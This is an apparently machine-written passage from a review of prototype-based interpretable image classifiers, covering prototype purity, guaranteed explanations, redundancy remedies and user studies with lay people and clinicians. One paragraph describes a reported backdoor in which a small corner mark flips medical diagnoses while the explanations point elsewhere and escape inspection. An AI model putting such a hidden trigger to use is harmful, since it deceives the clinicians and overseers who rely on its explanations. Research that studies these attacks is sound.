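| PIP-Net, before training with labels | ConvNeXt | 0.61 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.92 |

PIP-Net was clearly better than the others with the same type of backbone, but the increase in purity from 0.63 to 0.92 came from changing the backbone. Training with class labels also raised purity substantially, even though the gap had been attributed to class-based training. The combination seems to matter more than the label-free stage alone.

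Purity is an imperfect measure of shared meaning. A prototype that responds to anything bright blue is impure, although people would understand it at once, and one that responds to both red heads and blue heads is pure. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) compares whole images, instead of body parts, with their prototypes using LPIPS and DISTS, two measures designed to follow human judgements of similarity. On average, its prototypes scored 17% better than those of the best earlier model. But both measures rely on deep networks themselves, and they can show that two images look alike but not that the classifier matched them for that reason.

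PIP-Net's losses address one half of the semantic gap better than the other. The alignment loss trains the network to treat two versions of a patch alike, which addresses the right-to-left claim that patches similar to a person are also similar to the network. Schlinge and colleagues found that PIP-Net's prototypes were the most robust to low-level image changes of the three models they compared, and *OPAL* also reports the highest stability for PIP-Net. Neither loss directly stops suns and dogs from sharing a prototype, as long as both versions of each sun and each dog activate it and the other prototypes also appear in the batch.

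The scoring sheet also allows PIP-Net to give every class a score near zero when an image contains nothing familiar. When Nauta and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs, only 0.9% of car photographs passed. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this result with PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays. Those networks accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

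They also trained such models to change their diagnosis when a small mark appeared in a corner of the image, while the explanation pointed elsewhere. The mark changed the diagnosis in about 85% of cases. Inspecting the prototypes in advance could not reveal the tampering, because none of the prototype images contained the mark. Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for security-critical uses. These models predict labelled properties, such as "red wing", before they predict the class, but nobody had yet tested them against this kind of attack.

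### PCMNet

Small patches may also be a poor unit of meaning, since a car's grille or a bird's wing can extend over many locations. Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Patches*, replaced them with larger regions that the network learns to find from class labels alone. Their model, PCMNet, first divides the feature map among a few parts and a background region. It averages the features in each part to obtain a vector f_p, and training penalises

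max(0, ‖f_p − c_p‖ − 0.3)

where c_p is a learned centre for part p. A wing can therefore differ from the typical wing by up to 0.3 without penalty, which leaves room for differences between species. Another term keeps the centres of different parts at least 1.5 apart.

PCMNet then groups the vectors for each part within each class, and the centre of each group becomes a "concept". The bird model has 2,954 concepts. To classify an image, the network measures the cosine similarity between the image's parts and these concepts, then passes the results to a sparse linear layer.

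With a ResNet-50, PCMNet classified 84.7% of birds correctly, compared with 82.0% for PIP-Net. When Alehdaghi and colleagues covered the region around the most active concept, PCMNet's accuracy fell more gradually than that of PIP-Net or ProtoPNet. In the published version, Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) also report that PCMNet is more robust under adversarial conditions, where the stomach experiment showed ProtoPNet to be weak.

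The evidence that people would recognise the concepts is weaker. Alehdaghi and colleagues measured consistency by comparing the concept activations of different images. On birds, the average similarity was 58.6% within a species and 1.2% between species, compared with 54.8% and 7.8% for the best PIP-Net. But a network that output only the correct species would score 100% and 0% without explaining anything. Purity or a user study would be a more direct test.

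The explanation also omits features from outside the discovered parts, which go straight to the final layer without passing through any concept. Alehdaghi and colleagues include these features in the classifier to keep unusual details that identify a class, but a background cue could influence the classification by the same route.

### Splitting a prototype with a user's help

*Personalized Interpretability* takes a trained PIP-Net and repairs prototypes that mix two concepts, such as a head and a wing. Its method, YoursProtoP, searches a prototype's strongest patches for two groups that are each internally similar but different from each other. A user then labels the patches as concept A, concept B or something else.

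The software copies the prototype's kernel, the set of weights that computes its activation, and trains one copy on each concept. For a patch of concept A, the loss is −log p_A, where p_A is the first copy's activation. Because the softmax is taken across prototypes at each patch, raising one copy's activation tends to lower the other's. Another loss term keeps both copies inactive on unrelated patches. The rest of the network stays fixed, except for the final weights of the two new prototypes, which are trained briefly.

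The researchers tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three data sets, using the ten prototypes that the software rated most inconsistent:

| Data set | Judged inconsistent (%) | More consistent after the split (%) | Agreement between users on the labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89 |
| Cars | 86.1 | 84.2 | 87 |
| Pets | 70.6 | 80.4 | 50 |

The task took six to ten minutes on average. For birds, automatically splitting the ten selected prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%. But on a set of artificial birds, accuracy declined as the number of splits increased, so users may not be able to repair every prototype without losing accuracy.

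The ratings probably overstate how well the method works, because participants judged splits they had made themselves, with no random split for comparison. The low agreement on pets may mean that those prototypes mixed more than two concepts, which the method can't separate in one step. Or people may group the same patches differently. In that case, no single set of prototypes would suit everyone, and each user would need a separate version of the model.

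Labelling is also limited by the backbone, which stays fixed, so the two copies can only separate patches whose vectors already differ. If the backbone gives a head and a wing the same vector, the prototypes will still respond to both, however many patches the user labels correctly.

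## Do the few matches shown account for the prediction?

The prediction may depend on matches that the user does not see, even if every match shown is sound. A match is sound if the box is in the right place and the two patches look alike for the reason the network matched them. ProtoPNet's bird model adds up weighted similarities to 2,000 prototypes, but an explanation shows about ten.

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give a small example. A network tells emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

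| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor penguin scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal penguin scores 5 + 80 + 30 = 115. If the explanation shows only the strongest match, the user learns that the bird is a royal penguin because it has a royal's beak. A second photograph might have the same similarity of 8 to the royal's beak, but 6 to the emperor's beak and 7 to the neck patch. The royal penguin still scores 115, but the emperor penguin now scores 137, so the network classifies the second bird as an emperor even though the same explanation fits both photographs.

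### Sufficient and minimal explanations

To rule this out, Soria and colleagues define an Abductive Latent Explanation. It is a set of statements about an image's feature map, such as "the similarity to the royal's beak is 8", that is sufficient for the prediction:

for every image x, if the feature map of x satisfies the statements, the network assigns x to class c

The explanation is subset-minimal if dropping any one statement breaks this guarantee. A different set with fewer statements may still exist.

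The simplest version, top-k, lists the k highest similarities, so the user knows that no unlisted similarity exceeds the lowest one listed. The algorithm starts with the strongest match and adds the next strongest until no other class can win. To test whether a rival class could win, it gives each unlisted similarity the value that helps the rival most, which is the lowest listed similarity if the prototype favours the rival and zero if it favours the predicted class.

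In the penguin example, listing only the royal penguin's beak allows every other similarity to be as high as 8, so the emperor penguin could score 216 against the royal penguin's 120. Adding the neck patch, which has a similarity of 3, limits the remaining similarities to at most 3. In the worst case, the emperor penguin now scores 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal penguin 80 + 15 = 95, so two matches are sufficient to account for the prediction. The neck patch counts in favour of the emperor penguin, so a list of evidence for only the predicted class would have left it out.

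### Using the distances between prototypes

The prototypes have fixed positions, so a vector's distance to one prototype limits its distance to the others. Top-k does not use this limit and treats the unlisted similarities as if they could vary independently. Two further versions do use it, and each of their statements gives the distance between one location of the feature map and one prototype.

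The first version applies the triangle inequality to the ordinary, unsquared distance d. If z is the vector at a location and p and q are prototypes, then

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

If z is at distance 1 from p, and p is at distance 5 from q, then the distance from z to q must be between 4 and 6.

The second version combines several distances. If z is at distance 5 from both p and q, and p and q are 6 apart, z lies where the spheres of radius 5 around p and q intersect. The smallest ball containing that intersection is centred midway between p and q, with radius √(5² − 3²) = 4. Each further distance shrinks the ball or leaves it the same size, whereas an extra statement may add nothing under the triangle inequality.

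Both versions add the closest pairs of location and prototype until they have ruled out every rival class. They then try removing each pair and keep only those the guarantee needs. Earlier methods that guaranteed explanations in terms of pixels used general-purpose logic solvers, which are too slow for large images. Neither version needs a solver, but their explanations must cover the whole grid, because a location left out of the explanation could match any prototype perfectly.

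### How many matches a guarantee takes

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class on each of seven data sets. For handwritten digits, the top-k explanations had 8.8 matches on average. The table gives the average number of statements for the other six, separately for correct and wrong predictions:

| Data set | Prototypes | Top-k, correct | Top-k, wrong | Triangle, correct | Triangle, wrong |
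|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

When a bird prediction is correct, guaranteeing it takes 217 matches. For wrong bird predictions, the triangle version had to list every pairing of the 49 locations with the 2,000 prototypes.

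Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading, and that guaranteed explanations are often too large for people to read. The first conclusion goes too far for cars, where guaranteed explanations of correct predictions average 12.3 matches. Ten matches may well be enough for many individual cars.

They also attribute the large sizes to the networks rather than to a limitation of their method, which is only partly right. The CIFAR-10 network has a single location, so the two versions count the same thing there, yet for correct predictions one needs 36.9 statements and the other 6.6. The size therefore depends on how tightly the method bounds the unlisted similarities. All the versions also allow for combinations of similarities that no real image may produce, so shorter sufficient explanations could exist.

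Wrong predictions needed longer explanations on every data set where the comparison was possible, and Soria and colleagues suggest using explanation length as a sign of uncertainty. The gap between the two highest class scores might work as well, since a prediction with a narrow gap takes more matches to secure, and measuring the gap requires no extra computation.

An insufficient explanation can still be true. The royal penguin's beak did contribute 80 points. A display could add one line for everything it leaves out, which would be 35 points for the royal penguin and 47 for the emperor. The user could then check the total for this photograph, but couldn't tell which omitted features produced the points on the added line.

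### From the feature map to the class, but not from the pixels

The guarantee covers only the layers after the embedding. It proves that certain similarities lead to a certain class, whatever produced them. Hoffmann and colleagues added faint noise that made a bird's stomach match a head prototype, and a guarantee based on that match would still have been valid. The guarantee also doesn't show which pixels influenced the embedding at a location, or whether a person would consider the two patches alike.

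The proof is also narrow within its own domain, because it applies to a second image only if the listed similarities are exactly the same. Another photograph of the same penguin might have a similarity of 7.9 to the royal's beak, and the proof as stated would not cover it.

### Several prototypes for one wing

Matches can repeat each other, which makes long explanations more of a problem. In an example from *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026), six of the ten prototypes that ProtoPNet learned for one species showed nearly the same wing pattern.

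ProtoPNet's training does little to prevent prototypes of the same class from duplicating each other. The cluster cost is low once a single prototype of the class is close to the image, and no term penalises prototypes of the same class for being similar. Suppose a species' wing gives a similarity of 4, its tail gives 2, and neither resembles other species. Ten wing prototypes with weights of 1 add 40 points to the class score, while five of each add only 30, so the classification loss is lower with ten wing prototypes.

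The user then sees one piece of evidence as if it were ten. Duplicates also lengthen top-k explanations, which list each strong match separately. The triangle version avoids this because two identical prototypes are at distance zero from each other, so the input's distance to one determines its distance to the other.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* attributes the redundancy to neural collapse, in which a classifier late in training tends to give all examples of a class nearly the same embedding. If every location in every image of a class had the same vector μ, the best position for each of the class's prototypes would be μ, so the prototypes would all lie along one direction, however many there were.

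This result is a mathematical limit rather than a measurement, and it depends on a strong assumption. Researchers first observed neural collapse in the single vector that a network computes for a whole image. That vector can be constant even when the vectors for parts of the image differ. For example, if every bird has a head at (2, 0) and a wing at (0, 2), the average is always (1, 1), but the head and wing prototypes can remain distinct. The claim that the redundancy is inevitable without a hard geometric constraint is also hard to reconcile with the diversity that other models achieve.

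### A shared pool

One remedy is to use fewer prototypes. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) presents ProtoPool, which has a pool of 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species. Each species has ten slots. Each slot starts with a nearly equal probability for every prototype in the pool, and training gradually shifts the probability to a single prototype.

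An extra loss penalizes assigning the same prototype to two of a species' slots. It sums the cosine similarities between the slots' probability lists, so it is zero only if no two slots share a prototype. Without it, accuracy on birds fell from 85.5% to 82.4%. But the loss compares only the assignments, not the prototypes themselves, so two nearly identical wing prototypes in the pool could fill two slots without penalty.

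ProtoPool also subtracts the average of each similarity map from its maximum, which discourages prototypes that match the whole background. A map with the values 6, 0, 0 and 0 scores 4.5, while one with 6 everywhere scores zero. The subtraction made almost no difference to accuracy, but 40 online workers rated the highlighted features as more salient, at 3.66 out of 5 compared with 2.85.

With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPool classified 80.3% of birds correctly. Rymarczyk and colleagues list 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes and 82.7% for TesNet with 2,000, so ProtoPool's much smaller pool of prototypes reduced accuracy little, if at all.

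When classes share prototypes, a strong match may not explain why the model chose one class over another. In one example, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes, all for yellow feathers, and have three each of their own. If each shared prototype has the same weight for both species, the choice between the two depends only on the other six, however closely the image matches the shared ones.

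### Clusters of equal size

*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) forms prototypes by grouping image patches instead of training them by gradient descent. For each species, the method uses a transformer trained on unlabelled images to collect the vectors of all the patches that show the species, and discards the background. It then assigns each patch to one of the species' prototypes, maximising total similarity while giving every prototype about the same number of patches. Each prototype moves towards the average of its patches. The prototypes then stay fixed while further training adjusts the network around them.

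The equal shares keep the prototypes from all matching the wing. With 100 patches and five prototypes, each prototype must be assigned about 20. Accuracy was 9.25% without the constraints on the assignment and 91.02% for the full model. But equal shares do not guarantee one part per prototype. If the wing fills 60% of the bird, at least three of the five prototypes have to include wing patches, and a small part such as the beak has to share a prototype with something else.

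To measure redundancy, Zhu and colleagues draw a box of fixed size around each prototype's best match. Their distinctiveness score is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes of the correct class. Prototypes scattered over the background would also score well, so Zhu and colleagues separately measure how much of the object the prototypes cover.

Lin and Wright's results show why both measures are necessary. On scales from 0 to 1, PixPNet had the highest diversity (0.450) but the lowest coverage of body parts (0.250). ProtoPNet had a diversity of 0.152 and coverage of 0.443. Lin and Wright's own model gives each of a species' ten prototypes a separate attention head, which mixes information across locations in its own way. This raised diversity to 0.277. Penalising matches outside the bird raised it further to 0.427, with coverage of 0.596. More than half of the improvement in diversity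 therefore came from this penalty, which requires a mask of the bird for training.

### Perpendicular prototypes

A third approach keeps the prototypes of a class at right angles to each other. TesNet encourages this with a penalty, which the classification loss can outweigh. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* makes it a fixed constraint. If the columns of a matrix U are the prototypes of one class, training may only move between matrices that satisfy

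UᵀU = I

These matrices form what mathematicians call the Stiefel manifold. Every prototype has length 1 and every pair is perpendicular, so the prototypes cannot collapse into one direction. The contribution of prototype u is

σ · max over locations of (u · z)²

where z is the vector at a location and σ is a weight that cannot be negative. After each training step, the algorithm subtracts a small amount from σ and sets any negative result to zero, which removes prototypes that contribute little. Each class starts with ten, but most bird images activate only three and most car images four.

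With the ResNet-50 backbone, this model classified 88.4% of birds correctly, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet and 85.1% for the plain network. Removing the constraint lowered accuracy to 85.2% and consistency from 76.8% to 65.0%. Consistency measures whether a prototype marks the same body part in different images. The constraint is clearly useful, but these figures do not establish that neural collapse caused the original problem.

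Prototypes that are perpendicular in the embedding space can still highlight the same patch of the image. For example, a location with the vector (1, 1) matches the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally well. The model therefore needs a second penalty on overlapping heat maps. Squaring the dot product can also give different parts the same score. For the prototype u = (0.71, −0.71), a head at (1, 0) and a wing at (0, 1) both score about 0.5, although their dot products with u have opposite signs.

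*OPAL* provides further evidence that making prototypes perpendicular is not enough to prevent redundancy. It gives each class five fixed coordinates of the embedding instead of learned prototypes, and these are perpendicular by definition. Removing the competition between prototypes for each location increased redundancy. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 92.8% to 93.2% on pets and from 86.9% to 87.2% on dogs, so selecting a model by accuracy alone would have favored the more redundant one.

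### Size, diversity and accuracy

Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, extended the guarantees to other prototype models, which makes it possible to see whether the remedies also shorten sufficient explanations. The first column of figures gives their average top-k sizes on birds. The others come from Zhu and colleagues, who trained all four models with the same transformer backbone and five prototypes per class, except that ProtoPool's come from a shared pool:

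| Model | Matches needed for a guarantee | Distinctiveness (%) | Consistency (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 12.0 | 1.3 | 88.2 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 89.6 | 29.3 | 89.9 |
| TesNet | 58 | 81.9 | 58.6 | 90.4 |
| Non-parametric prototypes | not measured | 94.5 | 66.4 | 90.8 |

None of the remedies lowered accuracy in this comparison. ProtoPool's prototypes mark different places within an image, but their consistency is low, so a given prototype often marks different body parts in different images. Diversity alone is therefore a poor guide to whether users can make sense of the matches.

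ProtoPool's 67 matches are about 30% of its pool, while ProtoPNet's 314 are about 16% of its 2,000 prototypes. Soria and colleagues consider the percentage a fairer measure of a model's interpretability, because pruning prototypes would shorten any model's explanations. The number of matches matters more to someone reading the explanation.

PIP-Net needed the fewest matches on birds, at 18, though the number varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 38. Its scoring sheet is sparse, so a short list of matches determines the predicted class's score exactly, and no unlisted similarity can exceed 1. Even the best method for PIP-Net needed 103 matches on flowers and 30 on pets. Distance-based methods were often impractical on birds. For ProtoPNet, the version with intersecting spheres took about 41 minutes per image on average, compared with one second for top-k, and the same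 calculation for TesNet did not finish in the time allowed.

The three or four active prototypes per class in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* are not comparable with these figures, because they account only for the score of the predicted species. A guarantee also requires showing that none of the other 199 species scores higher, and at three prototypes each, those species have about 600 more.

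## Do these explanations help people judge a model?

An explanation that fully accounts for a prediction is still of little use if people can't use it to decide whether to trust the prediction. Researchers rarely test whether they can. Tomczyk and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first such tests of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in *HIVE*. They recruited 950 online workers, 50 for each of 19 studies, and most knew little about machine learning. For comparison, they also tested heat maps from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores for each class.

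Participants saw photographs of birds with explanations, but not the names of the predicted species. If the names had been shown, someone who knew what a cardinal looks like could have checked the prediction without using the explanation.

### Believing wrong predictions

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time and judged from its explanation whether it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. The distinction results here are for photographs that the model classified correctly:

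| Explanation | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Right choice out of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

People believed most predictions, whether they were right or wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, a user accepting predictions at ProtoPNet's rates would accept about 59 correct and 11 wrong ones out of every 100, so 85% of the accepted predictions would be right. With Grad-CAM the figure would be 81%, only slightly better than the 80% from accepting every prediction.

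Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The explanations may encourage it, since they mainly present evidence for the predicted class. Also, when a model is wrong, it has often picked a similar species, so some of the resemblance is real.

However, the studies had no group without explanations, so they cannot show that the explanations caused the trust. Participants may have assumed that the model was usually right. For ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, they may have been guessing, since their 53.6% error rate is within sampling error of 50%. With Grad-CAM, their error rate of 67.2% is clearly above 50%, so they did worse than if they had guessed.

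Users of EPIC in Borycki and colleagues' study also trusted wrong predictions too readily. With InfoDisent, people accepted 57.3% of the wrong bird predictions. The Grad-CAM results in their comparison match those from HIVE, so they come from different participants.

### Picking the right explanation out of four

Kim and colleagues also asked people which class the model had chosen, and the answers cast doubt on whether Grad-CAM's 71.2% in the distinction task is a clear win for heat maps. When the model was wrong, people with Grad-CAM maps identified its choice 53.6% of the time but the correct class only 26.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. They could often recognise the map of the highest-scoring class, which is the right answer whenever the model is right, but they could not use the maps to correct the model.

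Kim and colleagues did not run the distinction task on wrong predictions for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so the studies don't show whether prototypes help people find the right answer when the model is wrong.

The tasks also differed between methods. ProtoPNet's full explanations were too complex for lay participants, so Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical detail and kept the matched patches. For ProtoTree, they showed participants the model's path up to the last two steps and asked whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present. Participants scored 33.8%. If the two decisions were independent and equally difficult, they got each one right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Misunderstanding decision trees probably doesn't explain the low score, since participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly.

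Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06. This adds to the evidence of a semantic gap, although the scores may have varied too little for a correlation to show. In one example from the study, reproduced by Elhadri and colleagues, the scores ranged only from 0.960 to 0.993.

The rank correlations for ProtoPNet were −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value would indicate agreement. Neither was significant, but their p-values correspond to only ten data points, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement.

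Participants valued the explanations despite gaining little from them. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. Their confidence in their own understanding fell slightly after they saw their scores.

### Good prototypes, poor matches

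Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for relying on fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently, and for hiding the model's similarity scores. They also considered ProtoPNet's rectangles misleading and outlined the most active region instead. They then measured three things separately:

- whether a prototype shows a relevant, identifying part of the subject;
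- whether the region it matches in a new image shows the same thing;
- whether a person can predict the model's answer from its ten strongest matches.

They tested six prototype models on birds, cars and a small set of cat and dog species. Two of the models are new here. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, and SPARROW adds training terms that make prototypes more distinct:

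| Model | Prototypes judged good (%) | Matches judged similar (%) | Model's answer predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Matches were the weak point of every model. Participants found nearly all of TesNet's prototypes meaningful but accepted fewer than half of its matches. The true share of acceptable matches may be somewhat higher, because participants judged two at once and may have selected only the better one when both were acceptable.

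Davoodi and colleagues noticed that a model can classify well even when its prototypes are poor matches for the image regions it pairs them with. When TesNet had only one prototype for each of the seven animal classes, the prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched, but the model still reached about 88% accuracy.

The high scores in the last column are weak evidence that the pictures helped, because each prototype came with a class number and a relative confidence, and participants could often find the answer by counting which number appeared most. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every image for which the ten strongest prototypes alone would have changed the model's answer. This would exclude 88% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. Participants did badly with ProtoPool even on the remaining images, probably because each of its prototypes came with three class numbers.

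People do much worse when they have to compare explanations for similar classes. Borycki and colleagues asked people to choose between a model's two highest-scoring bird species. Accuracy was 51.5% with ProtoPNet, no better than guessing, and 67.9% with LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) reports a small study using ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles. Its 15 participants correctly guessed the class 98% of the time from ProtoPNet's prototypes, but only 55% from ProtoTree's. They found 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. People can therefore identify a class from a set of prototypes even if most of them add little.

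The 20% for ProtoTree and the 89.6% in the table come from different questions, so they do not contradict each other. A patch can clearly show part of a bird but give little information about the species at the end of the path.

### Heat maps compared with examples

Neither examples nor heat maps have a consistent advantage. In HIVE's agreement task, people believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, by 19.6 percentage points with ProtoPNet and 5.2 with Grad-CAM. But the difference was 18.0 points with BagNet's heat maps, so ProtoPNet's advantage over Grad-CAM does not come from examples as such. Examples also take longer to study, with ProtoPNet sessions averaging 13.6 minutes and Grad-CAM sessions 6.9.

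Tomczyk and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 with 33 people and newer models. Participants tried to identify the true species out of four candidates and, separately, to predict the model's answer:

| Explanation | True species identified (%) | Model's answer predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 | 33.3 |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 | 51.5 |

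PDiscoFormer is a transformer that learns to divide objects into parts, and IsoPartFormer is Tomczyk and colleagues' own model. The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, which would give each figure a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The researchers report only one significant difference, between these two models, so the study does not settle whether prototypes are better than heat maps.

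Examples may be more useful for anticipating failures. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with two groups of 25 people and a program that drives a simulated car. The program drove safely in ten familiar scenarios and failed in ten with new types of road and obstacles. Prototypes helped people anticipate the failures without making them more confident overall, the opposite of the pattern in HIVE.

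Many other user studies measure something other than whether explanations help people judge a model. Participants in the ProDG and *Personalized Interpretability* studies mostly reported which explanations they preferred or found consistent. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) also used a user study in *DisParQ* to support their claim that the model's visual concepts are consistent across images. People can recognise a consistent concept without knowing whether the model has used it correctly.

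### Why automatic scores predict human performance poorly

Kim and colleagues compared the Grad-CAM results with three automatic measures of how well a heat map lines up with the object. These measures were almost uncorrelated with people's confidence in a prediction and had no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction task.

The likely reason is that these scores measure how well a heat map covers the object, which the task does not depend on. If a model confuses two species of sparrow, its heat maps for both may cover the bird perfectly and score highly without helping the user decide between the species.

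Focusing on the object may even distract people. When participants were told the true class of photographs of everyday objects, their accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label led people to prefer maps that neatly covered the named object. However, the differences are small and could be due to chance.

Measures of faithfulness have a different limitation, which is that they compare the explanation with the model, not with what a person understands. On bird photographs, PDiscoFormer did better than ProtoViT on most of Tomczyk and colleagues' automatic tests. For example, the correlation between a part's stated contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and 0.11 for ProtoViT. Yet people predicted ProtoViT's answers more often. IsoPartFormer had both the highest correlation, 0.94, and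 the best results with people, so faithfulness may still help, but four models and one pilot study are too few to tell.

### Clinicians

Experts may use explanations differently from lay people judging birds. Elhadri and colleagues report that researchers seldom test prototype models with experts on real tasks because of the cost and effort. Medical research has the same gap. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 offered explicit explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful. Some evaluations rely on a single expert, such as the radiologist who commented on ProtoPNet's explanations of breast masses in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025).

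Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough test in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. They adapted ProtoPNet to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar judged 65 images in each of three stages: without help, with the model's estimate, and with the estimate and its explanation.

The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this change was not significant. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by always accepting its estimate.

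Individual results differed widely from the average. With explanations, six clinicians' errors fell, by up to 7.1 days, and four clinicians' errors rose, by up to 4.6 days. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. One clinician complained that "the heat maps and boxes often bore no relationship to the test image". Another lost interest in the model and stopped looking at its predictions, and their error rose by 4.4 days. A poor explanation can therefore do harm by turning people away from good advice.

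Explanations slightly increased the clinicians' confidence but did not significantly change their trust in the model or how often they relied on it appropriately. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The stages always came in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head, not by judging its appearance, so the task was unfamiliar even to them.

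Studies of other kinds of explanation also find that experts can trust a model too much. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians using explanations such as text reports and marked regions. Although 88% considered it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, half trusted false diagnoses. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance particularly to time pressure and explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

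### Face matching and image retrieval

User studies of explained similarity scores seem to be even scarcer. In *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) produce separate heat maps for the similarities and differences between two faces, and support them with visual examples and automatic measurements. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) proposes that people could use such maps to decide difficult cases, but leaves testing this to future work. Online workers compared Zhu and colleagues' maps for image pairs, but judged only which looked more reasonable.

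Face matching would suit a controlled experiment better than HIVE's bird task, where participants would have had nothing to judge without a species name or an explanation. In face matching, people can compare the two photographs themselves, so researchers could show everyone the system's answer, give heat maps to only half the participants, and measure how often each group accepts a false match.
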